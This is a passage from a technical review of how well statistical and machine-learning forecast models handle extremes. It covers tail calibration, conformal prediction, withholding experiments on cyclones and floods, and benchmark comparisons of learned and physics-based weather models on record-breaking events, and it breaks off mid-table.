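The normal forecast above was only roughly calibrated. If a forecaster issues the same distribution every time and the PITs are perfectly even, that distribution must be the true one, including its tail. When forecasts vary from case to case, perfectly even PITs no longer guarantee this.

Allen and colleagues give an example in which outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin and issues either a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 or one from 0 to 2. PIT values fall between 0.5 and 1 under the lower forecast and between 0 and 0.5 under the higher one. Together they spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the forecaster passes the usual check perfectly. The true chance of an outcome above 0.9 is 10%, but the two forecasts put it at 5% and 55%, or 30% on average. For outcomes above 0.99, the average forecast probability is about 25 times too high.

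Errors can cancel in the tail too. In another of their examples, outcomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The forecaster's probability of exceeding a high threshold is 1.5 times the true probability in a random half of cases and 0.5 times the true probability in the rest. The average probability is right, and so are the forecast sizes of the excesses, so the forecaster passes both tail conditions. Someone who has to act on a single forecast still gets a probability that is 50% too high or 50% too low.

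 A true chance of 2%, for example, becomes a forecast of 3% or 1%.

Ordinary calibration does carry over to the tail if it holds separately for every distribution the forecaster issues, meaning that the outcomes of all cases given the same forecast follow that forecast. Statisticians call this stronger property *auto-calibration*, and Allen and colleagues prove that it implies its counterpart in the tail. Auto-calibration is hard to test, however, because a forecaster may never issue exactly the same distribution twice.

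A practical substitute is to group cases by something known in advance, such as the season or the type of weather, and run the tail checks within each group. This also detects a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution. Such a forecaster is auto-calibrated, so they pass every check on the pooled cases, but they fail within groups whose risks differ.

Ordinary calibration checks can also understate a forecast's reliability in the tail. A forecast that is wrong about common outcomes but exactly right above some threshold fails these checks, even though it is tail calibrated. In practice, models that assume a particular shape for the tail are the greater danger, because training fits them mostly to common outcomes.

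### Rainfall in Europe

Allen and colleagues tested this on one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, which gave them 81,548 pairs of forecast and observation. They started from ECMWF's 51-member physics-based ensemble and compared four forecasts:

- the raw ensemble;
- a smoothed version, which replaces the members with a logistic distribution of the same mean and standard deviation;
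- a statistically corrected version that also uses a logistic distribution;
- a corrected version that uses a generalised extreme value distribution, the family that extreme value theory provides for maxima.

They fitted both corrections by minimizing the average CRPS over 20 years of past forecasts. They then checked the tail at 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, which roughly 3%, 1% and 0.5% of observations exceeded.

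The raw ensemble's members were too close together, and its calibration grew worse as the threshold rose. Both corrections made the forecasts much more reliable overall. But the corrected logistic forecasts remained badly calibrated for heavy rain because their tails were too light, while the extreme value version was well calibrated both overall and for heavy rain. The logistic version still had an average CRPS about 1% better. A weather service that chose by average score and then ran the usual calibration check would therefore have picked the logistic version, despite its poor calibration for heavy rain.

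Statistical tests rejected even the better model's forecasts of how far rainfall would exceed 5 and 10 millimetres. They did not reject its forecasts of the excess over 15 millimetres, but its forecast of how often rainfall would exceed that threshold was borderline, with a p-value of 0.04. The tests treat all the pairs as independent, but one band of rain can soak many stations on the same day, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

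A poorly chosen distribution can also lead a model to forecast extremes too often. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that a corrected physics-based ensemble looked calibrated overall but forecast heat records too often, while a learned ensemble was well calibrated both overall and on records.

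### Training for the tail: wind in the United Kingdom

If ordinary training leaves the tail miscalibrated, developers can try changing the loss function that the model is trained to minimize. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach on three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 UK stations. The researchers used data from April 2019 to December 2020 to train models to correct the Met Office's global ensemble, then tested them on the following 15 months. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme.

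The study compared three kinds of model. The simplest is a linear model that outputs a normal distribution cut off at zero. The second is a neural network that outputs the same kind of distribution but can learn nonlinear relationships. The most flexible is a generative network, which assumes no particular distribution and produces 250 possible wind speeds for each forecast.

Trained on the CRPS alone, the linear model looked well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light. More flexible models did not solve the problem. Wessel and colleagues trained each network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions of the first network had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, yet their tails ranged from reasonably calibrated to severely miscalibrated. All 100 versions of the generative network were miscalibrated in the tail. Retraining a model can therefore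 greatly change its reliability on extremes while barely changing its benchmark score.

The researchers then added one of three terms to the training loss: a penalty for overall miscalibration, a penalty for tail miscalibration, or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table gives the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone, with all three terms at the same nominal weight. Negative numbers mean the model got worse. The figures for the networks compare averages over 100 versions.

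| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Overall penalty | −10 | +17 | −0.3 |
| Linear | Tail penalty | +65 | −187 | −4.8 |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | +45 | −14 | −0.1 |
| Neural network | Overall penalty | −59 | +41 | −0.1 |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2 | −16 | −0.1 |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | +49 | +10 | −0.1 |
| Generative network | Overall penalty | +33 | +15 | 0.0 |
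| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57 | −42 | −1.0 |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | +49 | +1 | −0.2 |

The weighted CRPS gave the best trade-off. It removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in all three models and made the ordinary CRPS at most 0.2% worse. The tail penalty reduced tail miscalibration further in two of the models but worsened performance on ordinary cases more. The 187% deterioration in the linear model's overall calibration looks large because the model had little overall miscalibration to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened.

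For the neural network, the penalty for overall miscalibration improved overall calibration by 41% but made tail calibration 59% worse. Improving calibration on ordinary cases can therefore worsen it in the tail. The tail penalty made the network's 100 versions much more alike but hardly changed their average tail calibration, partly because it slightly harmed versions whose tails were already well calibrated.

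Wessel and colleagues also tried penalizing only errors in how far extremes exceeded the threshold. The networks then moved a large amount of probability above the threshold, which improved the predicted sizes of the excesses but made the models forecast far too many extremes. This is the forecaster's dilemma occurring in training, because a loss that ignores how often extremes occur favors models that overpredict them.

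Some ways of combining the two tail conditions can hide errors in both. Allen and colleagues suggest plotting the occurrence ratio multiplied by the share of Z values no higher than u, for each u from 0 to 1. For a calibrated forecaster, the result is close to u. But if the tail is too light, the ratio is too high and the share too low, so the errors can offset each other. Wessel and colleagues show that the errors can also offset each other when the tail is too heavy. They forecast standard normal outcomes with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and the plot looked reasonable even though both parts were wrong. Their own measure multiplies the ratio by the sorted Z values, which makes the two errors reinforce each other.

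Even the direction of a tail error is easy to misread. The 2025 preprint of *Enforcing tail calibration* describes the linear model's tail as too heavy, while the published version calls it too light. The study's extremes are also fairly moderate, since a wind of 12.5 metres per second is a strong breeze, not a destructive storm. Wessel and colleagues wanted to use higher thresholds but did not have enough data.

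### Guarantees that hold only on average

*Conformal prediction* turns the output of any regression or classification model into a set of values guaranteed to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A developer sets aside n cases that the model has not trained on and computes an error score for each. For 90% coverage, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. The set for a new case contains every value whose score would be no higher than the cutoff. The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, which means roughly that it comes from the same source and that the order of the cases carries no information.

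*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) explains that the coverage guarantee applies to the average over all cases, and that it is generally impossible to guarantee the same coverage for each input. If 1% of cases are extreme, a method that covers 90.9% of ordinary cases and none of the extreme ones still has the promised overall coverage of about 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to a classifier or language model that states its confidence. A model might give 10,000 answers with 95% confidence, 9,900 to ordinary questions and 100 to rare ones. If it gets 95.5% of the ordinary questions right but only 45% of the rare ones, its overall accuracy is 94.995%. A check on all the answers together would find almost no calibration error, even though the model gets most of the rare questions wrong.

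Calibrating separately on a rare group fixes this if the developer can recognize the group from the inputs and has enough examples. A finite interval requires at least 99 examples for 99% coverage and 9,999 for 99.99%. In general, with n examples, if the allowed miss rate α is below 1/(n + 1), the required rank is beyond that of the largest score. The method then returns an infinitely wide interval, which meets the coverage guarantee but is useless.

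Intervals close to that limit are finite but unreliable. With 1,000 calibration cases and 99.9% coverage, the largest score alone determines the width of every interval. The guarantee holds on average across possible calibration sets, but by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, the set actually drawn has about a 5% chance of giving a miss rate above 0.3%, three times the intended rate.

Pasche and colleagues get finite intervals at extreme coverage levels by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest calibration scores and extrapolating. Because the fit may underestimate the score needed for the target coverage, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for that score. For 99.9% coverage, for example, a developer could use the upper 99.95% confidence bound on the score that 99.95% of cases fall below. In their application to one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow,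 the standard method gave intervals that either were uninformative or missed too many high flows, and the new method improved coverage.

The extrapolation weakens the guarantee, however. Standard conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the extended method reaches its target coverage only in the limit of large data and under certain assumptions. For a finite calibration set, its coverage depends on whether errors larger than any yet observed follow the fitted tail.

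## Experiments that withhold extremes from training

Testers can't easily find out how a model would handle an event worse than any on record, because they have no such event to test it on. Researchers can work around this by removing the strongest events from the training data, retraining the model from scratch, and testing it on events as strong as those they removed. If the model forecasts them well after learning only from weaker events, it can extrapolate.

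Comparing finished models can't isolate the ability to predict extremes unlike any in the training data. Two weather models may differ in their data, resolution, architecture and loss function, and any of these could explain why one does better on a record storm. A model may also succeed because its training data contained a similar storm from somewhere else. In a withholding experiment, researchers control which extremes the training data includes.

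### Removing strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in weather forecasting, reported in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The researchers used FourCastNet, a learned NVIDIA model that forecasts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger ones have lower central pressure. In ERA5, central pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa) correspond roughly to Categories 3–5, and the researchers defined Category 5 as below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

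They trained five versions of the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015:

| Version | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data |
| Random | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No Western Pacific | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
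| No North Atlantic | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. They ran each trained model from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, which gave 5,100 forecasts per version from an early stage of the storms and another 5,100 from a later stage.

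The forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023 are typical. Lee's pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. Almost all forecasts from the full and random versions went below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening, and none went below 980 hPa in five days.

The same happened across the 20 storms. When forecasts started a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day, but then the forecast storm almost stopped deepening. When forecasts started a day after that point, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. No forecast reached the lowest pressure in ERA5, and the few that reached 970 hPa did so only because the simulation was becoming unstable. The full version also made storms too weak, but by much less.

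A forecasting centre that compared the three versions using ordinary tests would have missed that one of them couldn't forecast Category 5 storms. All three forecast the storms' tracks about equally well, probably because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare. The paper's Supporting Information also shows that they had similar errors for upper-air pressure patterns and winds, worldwide and in the tropics, and made similar forecasts of Category 1–2 storms.

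Sun and colleagues could rule out the amount of training data as the cause, because the random version had just as little and did well. They could also rule out a lack of low pressures, because the training data still contained many deep cyclones outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, and their low pressure often comes without the strong winds that accompany it in a tropical cyclone. The model evidently did not transfer what it had learned from these storms to tropical cyclones.

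The researchers also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around the storm, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5 follows this balance closely. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the full version and from the version without strong cyclones both broke it, to a similar degree. Breaking the law therefore doesn't explain why only one of them failed, and enforcing it might not help.

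Training on strong storms from other basins did help. The versions trained without one basin's storms predicted that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. They still did worse than the full version. The version without Western Pacific storms matched the full version on only three of the 13 test storms there, perhaps because the Western Pacific accounts for about half of the samples with strong cyclones. Removing North Atlantic storms takes away only about 9% of those samples, so it tests transfer between basins more cleanly, but there are only four test storms.

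### A bias in what remains

Removing strong storms from the training data also removed examples of weaker storms about to strengthen, which makes the failure harder to interpret. The model learns from sequences of states six hours apart, so Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two samples before each strong one. As a result, the only storms left near 990 hPa were those whose pressure did not fall below 988 hPa in the next 12 hours.

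Suppose that half of all storms at 990 hPa deepen by 6 hPa in the next six hours and half weaken by 2 hPa. The average change is a fall of 2 hPa. Removing the deepening storms from training leaves only examples in which pressure rises by 2 hPa, so a model that fits the data well will forecast that storms at 990 hPa weaken. This is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, because selecting training cases by outcome biases the model towards mild forecasts.

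The version trained without strong cyclones may thus have failed because it couldn't extrapolate, because it learned from its data that storms stop deepening near 988 hPa, or both. In the basin experiments, the training data still included storms from other oceans that kept deepening. Withholding cases by their outcome can teach a model a false limit whenever chance or unmeasured conditions help determine which cases become extreme.

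### Dubai's rain in 2024

The basin results suggest that a model can forecast an event that is new to a region if its training data included a similar event elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in already trained models in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. They call learning from weaker local events *extrapolation* and learning from equally strong or stronger events in other regions *translocation*.

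The test case is the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 in the training data. Five days ahead, two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres, and a third, FuXi, forecast about 25. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast the storm quite accurately, which shows that it was predictable from physics.

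Humidity and northward wind near the surface were each high but within their local training range. Only their combination, which carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north, was new to the area. A test that checks one variable at a time, like the one Zhang and colleagues use, would not have flagged either one.

Similar storms in the northern mid-latitudes had brought up to 126 millimetres of rain in 12 hours during the training period, so translocation, or learning from other regions, was possible. To see whether it happened, the researchers measured how much GraphCast's six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai changed in response to small changes in the input elsewhere. The forecast was sensitive to changes across nearly the whole globe, which makes translocation plausible but doesn't prove it.

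The team fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data because retraining it from scratch would have cost too much. Sun (2026), in the conference abstract *人工智能如何学会预报区域性"灰天鹅"极端天气?* (roughly, "How does AI learn to forecast regional gray swan weather?"), reports that capping the rainfall from similar storms outside Dubai made the Dubai forecast substantially worse. GraphCast's forecast therefore depended on what it had learned about storms elsewhere. Weaker local storms may still have contributed, because the model also learned from the capped data that such storms never bring more rain than the cap.

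The evidence against extrapolation is weaker. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest comparable storms of 2020–2023, which peaked at about 90 to 100 millimetres, and found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 millimetres. But GraphCast's training data included stronger storms, so these forecasts didn't require extrapolation. Because the storms were chosen for their high rainfall, even a good forecast of the mean would also look too low. Part of the shortfall comes from smoothing, because neural networks learn large-scale patterns more readily than small-scale ones. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 millimetres five days ahead to 44 one day ahead, which suggests that the event's rarity was not the model's main problem.

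Forecasting ERA5's rainfall well is also not the same as forecasting rainfall on the ground well. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 millimetres at Dubai airport and a national record of 259.5 millimetres in 24 hours. Those are readings at single points over a longer period, so they aren't directly comparable with ERA5's 60 millimetres, but they measure the rain that drains and runways have to handle.

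### The remedy announced in 2026

According to GlobeNewswire's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?*, an April 2026 press release about this research, researchers at the University of Chicago, New York University and the École Normale Supérieure had shown that combining AI with physics-based models makes it possible to forecast gray swans. The release added that as few as five simulated extremes could substantially improve an AI model's ability to predict such events.

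The release points to a SIAM News article in which Sun and colleagues summarize the cyclone experiment and call the combined approach promising, but the article contains no result about five cases. The research paper that best matches the release in authors and method, *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025), addresses a different question. It estimates how often extreme heatwaves occur in PlaSim, a simplified climate model.

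The method runs 400 PlaSim simulations at once. At intervals, a learned emulator forecasts which of them are heading towards a heatwave, and the algorithm duplicates those and drops others, keeping track of the probabilities. This gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The emulator, trained on 100 years of PlaSim data, was much less reliable on its own. When the researchers used it to simulate heatwaves directly, it got the frequency wrong even for events expected about once a decade.

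Lancelin and colleagues suggest adding the simulated extremes to the training data of future emulators, but they did not test whether this improves forecasts. They also leave open how well PlaSim's heatwaves match real ones. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, propose creating training examples another way, by making small changes to the starting conditions of ordinary hurricanes until a much more dangerous storm results.

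### Floods withheld from river models

Hydrologists ran a similar experiment earlier and got a more favourable result for learned models. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict river flow from weather in several hundred US catchments. They trained only on years in which the peak flow stayed below the five-year flood, the level a river exceeds in about one year in five. They then tested the models on years with larger peaks.

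Their main learned model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information about past rain and snow from one day to the next. It remained more accurate on the withheld floods than both the Sacramento model, a simpler representation of how water moves through soil, and the process-based US National Water Model. The comparison with the Sacramento model is fairer because Frame and colleagues could calibrate that model on the same restricted years, while the National Water Model came already calibrated. They also tried an LSTM that must conserve water, but it did worse on extremes than the ordinary one. As with the wind balance in cyclones, a physical constraint did not guarantee better extrapolation.

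In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss catchments and then fed it artificial storms of increasing intensity. Its predicted flow levelled off. The predicted share of rain that ran off into the river fell as the storms grew, although saturated ground should shed a larger share.

Part of the reason lies in the form of the network. An LSTM's prediction is a weighted sum of internal values, each between −1 and 1:

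y = b + w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ

However much rain falls, the predicted runoff y can't exceed b + |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. For the Swiss model, this ceiling was 73 millimetres a day, but the training data contained a flow of 183 millimetres a day, so the model could not have reproduced the largest flood it had trained on. In practice, its predictions levelled off before its internal values reached their limits, because the gates that control what enters its memory let in less and less of the additional rain. A larger network or more varied data helped, but did not reliably solve the problem.

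These results conflict less than they seem to. Frame and colleagues tested whether the LSTM was better than the alternatives, which it can be while still underestimating the largest peaks. Their threshold was also moderate. A flood above the five-year level in a dry catchment may be smaller, per square kilometre, than an ordinary flood in a wet one, and a single network trained on hundreds of catchments can learn from both. Translocation is therefore possible when floods are withheld river by river, but not when strong cyclones are removed from the entire tropics.

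The conflict is real for floods near or above the ceiling, where good predictions of withheld five-year floods are no evidence that the network can respond to more rain. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2025) reported results consistent with this in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation to extreme events*. Their hybrid of a neural network and a conceptual river model performed much like an LSTM in most cases, but it had slightly smaller errors on the most extreme floods and could produce higher peaks. Baste and colleagues' test with artificial storms is also limited, because nobody has measured the floods those storms would cause. The researchers had to judge the predictions by hydrological reasoning and by comparison with a hybrid model.

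### What extrapolation requires

Two functions can agree on all the training data and differ completely beyond its range. More data from the same range won't show which is right, so every extrapolation depends on an assumption. Often that assumption is built into the model without anyone choosing it. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it can never predict a value above the highest one in its training data. A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually follows a straight line in any direction. The kind of LSTM used to predict river flow has a maximum value it can output.

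Recent work in statistics states such assumptions explicitly. In *Extrapolation-aware nonparametric statistical inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume that the function is never steeper or shallower outside the data than it is somewhere inside. If its slope ranges from 1 to 3 within the data and its value at the edge, x = 10, is 20, then at x = 14 it must lie between 24 and 32. The range widens with distance from the data, so users can see that the prediction is becoming less certain. But the assumption would fail for a river whose catchment becomes saturated for the first time, because runoff would then rise more steeply than anywhere in the data.

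Shen and Meinshausen, in *Engression*, use random variation in the data to learn about the function beyond it. Their method relies on noise entering before the function acts:

Y = g(X + η)

Suppose X is measured rainfall, η is the difference between the measurement and the rain that actually fell, and Y = g(X + η) is the river's flow. If the highest measurement is 100 millimetres, but up to 20 more fell on some of the days with that measurement, the highest flows on those days show how the river responds to 120. With enough data, and if g always increases and η is independent of X, the spread of flows at 100 millimetres reveals g up to 120. If the noise is instead added after g is applied, as in Y = g(X) + η, the spread contains no information about g beyond 100. A model trained only to predict the mean ignores the spread, so the method trains the model to fit the entire distribution of outcomes.

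*Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) uses extreme value theory to bound the error beyond the training range. The method rescales the predictor and the outcome so that both have tails of a standard shape, then assumes that the relationship between them is simple near the edge of the data. The bound depends on this assumption, which holds for many common models, but a new physical mechanism could break it.

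Withholding extremes can test these assumptions only within the range of past data. If a researcher removes the most extreme tenth of events from training and the method predicts them well, the assumption held across that tenth, but it may still fail for the first event more extreme than any on record.

### How far the results extend

Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to fail in the same way, because they also learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has repeated the cyclone experiment on a range of larger models. The team chose FourCastNet largely because it was available and took little computing power to train. Even so, training one copy took about a week on four processors, and the study needed 25 copies.

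FourCastNet may also be an unfavourable choice. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes a test in which learned models forecast a 2017 storm in California under altered climate conditions and were compared with a physics-based model. AFNO (the design FourCastNet uses) and a related design lost almost all of the effect of the stronger climate change within 24 hours. A failure by FourCastNet is therefore weak evidence about designs that retain more of such an effect.

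The cyclone experiment also required the model to extrapolate a long way, from Category 2 storms to Category 5. A forecasting centre's model, by contrast, has trained on every Category 5 storm in ERA5 and may only need to forecast one slightly stronger. Removing the strongest storms in stages would show how quickly skill declines as the gap from the training data widens. Sun and colleagues also caution that models might learn some other kinds of extremes from weaker examples, even though FourCastNet couldn't do so for cyclones.

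One recent withholding experiment did produce events beyond the training range. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, a generative model of rainfall. Its developers removed from the training data 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and an instruction to generate an extreme one, and many of the generated storms fell in the excluded range. This task is easier than the one Sun and colleagues set, because StormGen only had to produce extreme storms on instruction, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a particular storm would become extreme. The result also doesn't establish that StormGen generates such storms at the right frequency.

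Newer forecasting models may do better than FourCastNet without having learned to extrapolate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and finds that the two in operational form outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. Those models had strong cyclones in their training data, so researchers would need to retrain them without such storms to tell how much of that skill would remain.

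## Forecast archives tested on record-breaking weather

Retraining a weather model without the strongest storms in its training data takes a lot of computing, and few groups have done it. Existing forecasts are much easier to obtain. WeatherBench 2, a public archive, holds forecasts by learned and physics-based models for the same dates, along with the data needed to check them. Five studies from 2026 used it to test how well models forecast record-breaking weather, and they reached different conclusions.

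### Why single events give different answers

Before these studies, most of the evidence came from single events and was conflicting. Zhang and colleagues review several cases. Learned models tended to track tropical cyclones better than physics-based ones but made the strongest storms too weak. A learned seasonal model struggled when the North Atlantic Oscillation, a swing in air pressure that shapes Europe's winters, went beyond its training range. GraphCast, however, successfully forecast the Dubai rain of 2024. Wessel and colleagues add studies of mid-latitude storms in which learned models fell short on the strongest winds.

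Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of the European heatwave of July 2022 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. At noon UTC on 19 July, London, Paris and Brussels all exceeded their temperature records for 1979–2017.

For London, the ensembles gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. By 36 hours ahead, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too cool, while the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the observed one. In Paris, all three ensembles captured the heat, but the learned ones converged on it earlier. In Brussels, the learned ensembles were too hot at first, and the physics-based one was too cool at every lead time shown. Someone who saw only the early Brussels forecasts might have concluded that learned models exaggerate extremes.

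A case study also contains no false alarms, because the researcher chooses the event after it has happened. And a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, since a forecast that gave a 5% chance of a record may have been a good one even though the record occurred.

### A full year of records

Zhang and colleagues avoided hand-picking events by using every heat, cold and wind record from 2020, roughly 249,000 in total. They compared three deterministic learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES on these records.

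Over all cases, every learned model had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and all except Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But on the record-breaking cases alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller after day five.

The learned models' forecasts also tended to be too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. HRES's errors on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly. The learned models forecast too few records, whereas HRES forecast about as many as its own reference data contain. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if they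 had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, and called this a structural problem with extrapolation.

The result held in 2018, when conditions in the tropical Pacific were quite different, and across seasons and climate zones. It held when the analysis kept only the largest exceedance at each grid point in each month, which reduces repeated counting of one hot spell. It also held when a 31-day window replaced calendar months, which left 90,471 heat records.

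Two details of the set-up even favoured the learned models. The version of GraphCast that forecast 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, two years past the end of the baseline period used to define records. The learned forecasts also started from ERA5 fields, which use observations from up to nine hours after the starting time, compared with three hours for HRES.

Errors on observed records don't reflect false alarms, so Zhang and colleagues also measured *precision*, the share of forecast records that occurred, and *recall*, the share of actual records that the model forecast. They shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down to trace how precision falls as recall rises. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than the learned models.

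A further check selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping only those in which both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record. This check used an operational version of GraphCast, fine-tuned on ECMWF's own analyses. HRES again had smaller errors. The fine-tuning data covered 2016–2021, so if anything GraphCast had an unfair advantage in 2020.

Selecting cases by forecast removes the reward for exaggeration, but this version of the check drops every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, and missing such records was its main weakness. It also drops every false alarm that only HRES raised. The sample is much smaller, and the analyses used as the truth were HRES's own starting fields, a choice that mattered a great deal in later studies.

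### How much averaging can explain

Wessel et al., Van Velthoven et al. and Biegert et al. all object to comparing these models by their errors on record-breaking weather. Unlike HRES, a model trained on squared error forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of the mean is on average less extreme than the actual weather in cases selected for being extreme.

An example shows how far this objection applies. Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average, and two models have the same information, so each model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. The first model's forecasts vary as much as real temperatures do, as a physics-based model's should. The second model shrinks those forecasts towards the average by a tenth, which makes them the best possible forecasts of the mean outcome given that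 information.

| Cases scored | Measure | Full-range model | Mean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Root mean squared error | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Outcome of 3 | Average shortfall | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Outcome of 3 | Root mean squared error | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Outcome of 4 | Average shortfall | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Outcome of 4 | Root mean squared error | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The mean model is slightly better over all cases but clearly worse on extremes, and its shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern, yet neither model in the example has difficulty extrapolating. A shortfall that grows with the margin is therefore not evidence that the learned weather models have a cap, though they might still have one.

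However, the objection depends on the two models having equal information. If HRES were just a random draw from the outcomes that a learned model averages, it would have no advantage on records. In the earlier example, there is a 30% chance of wind at 40 metres per second and a 70% chance of wind at 10. When the wind reaches 40, the mean forecast of 19 is 21 too low. A random draw is right 30% of the time and 30 too low otherwise, so it is also 21 too low on average. Its root mean squared error is larger, at about 25 compared with 21 for the mean forecast.

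HRES must therefore have some other advantage on records. It might follow the outcome more closely than a random draw would, be biased towards extremes, or share errors with the data used as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records, HRES was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. Their explanation, that a single run doesn't shrink towards the mean, is incomplete, because a randomly chosen ensemble member would be warmer than the mean only about half the time. HRES's finer grid and its close link to the analyses used as the truth could both contribute.

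### The same forecasts under different scores

In a preprint from June 2026, Biegert and colleagues recalibrated the models' forecasts before scoring them on extremes, so that the models could be compared on equal terms. They used 2020 forecasts from the same four models, this time covering the whole globe on a coarser 1.5-degree grid, and scored every model against ERA5.

On monthly records, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. The models' ranking also changed little as the threshold rose from ordinary values to records. If the learned models' forecasts became uninformative near the edge of the training data, their scores relative to HRES should have worsened there.

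The researchers also tested how much of this benefit a forecaster could get without knowing the outcomes in advance. They fitted corrections for Pangu-Weather and HRES to 2018–2019 data and applied them to 2020. The two models mostly ranked in the same order at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but their scores generally fell further behind those from the original recalibration as the thresholds became more extreme, particularly at short lead times. The original recalibration is therefore better evidence of how much information the forecasts contain than of how much a weather service could use.

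The October 2026 study by Biegert and colleagues, co-authored by Zhang, the first author of the original study, compares HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a newer learned model, on weather records set on land in 2022. All four models start from the same ECMWF analyses, which the study also uses as the truth when scoring the forecasts.

When the researchers scored only cases in which a record occurred, they reproduced the original finding that HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind. When they recalibrated the forecasts first, HRES was still best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones, and Aurora and GraphCast did better on cold records at medium and long lead times. When they scored the same underlying forecasts by threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times.

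The researchers also counted each model's errors. The table shows the percentage of actual records that each model missed and the percentage of the records it forecast that were false alarms, over lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Cold: missed | Cold: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
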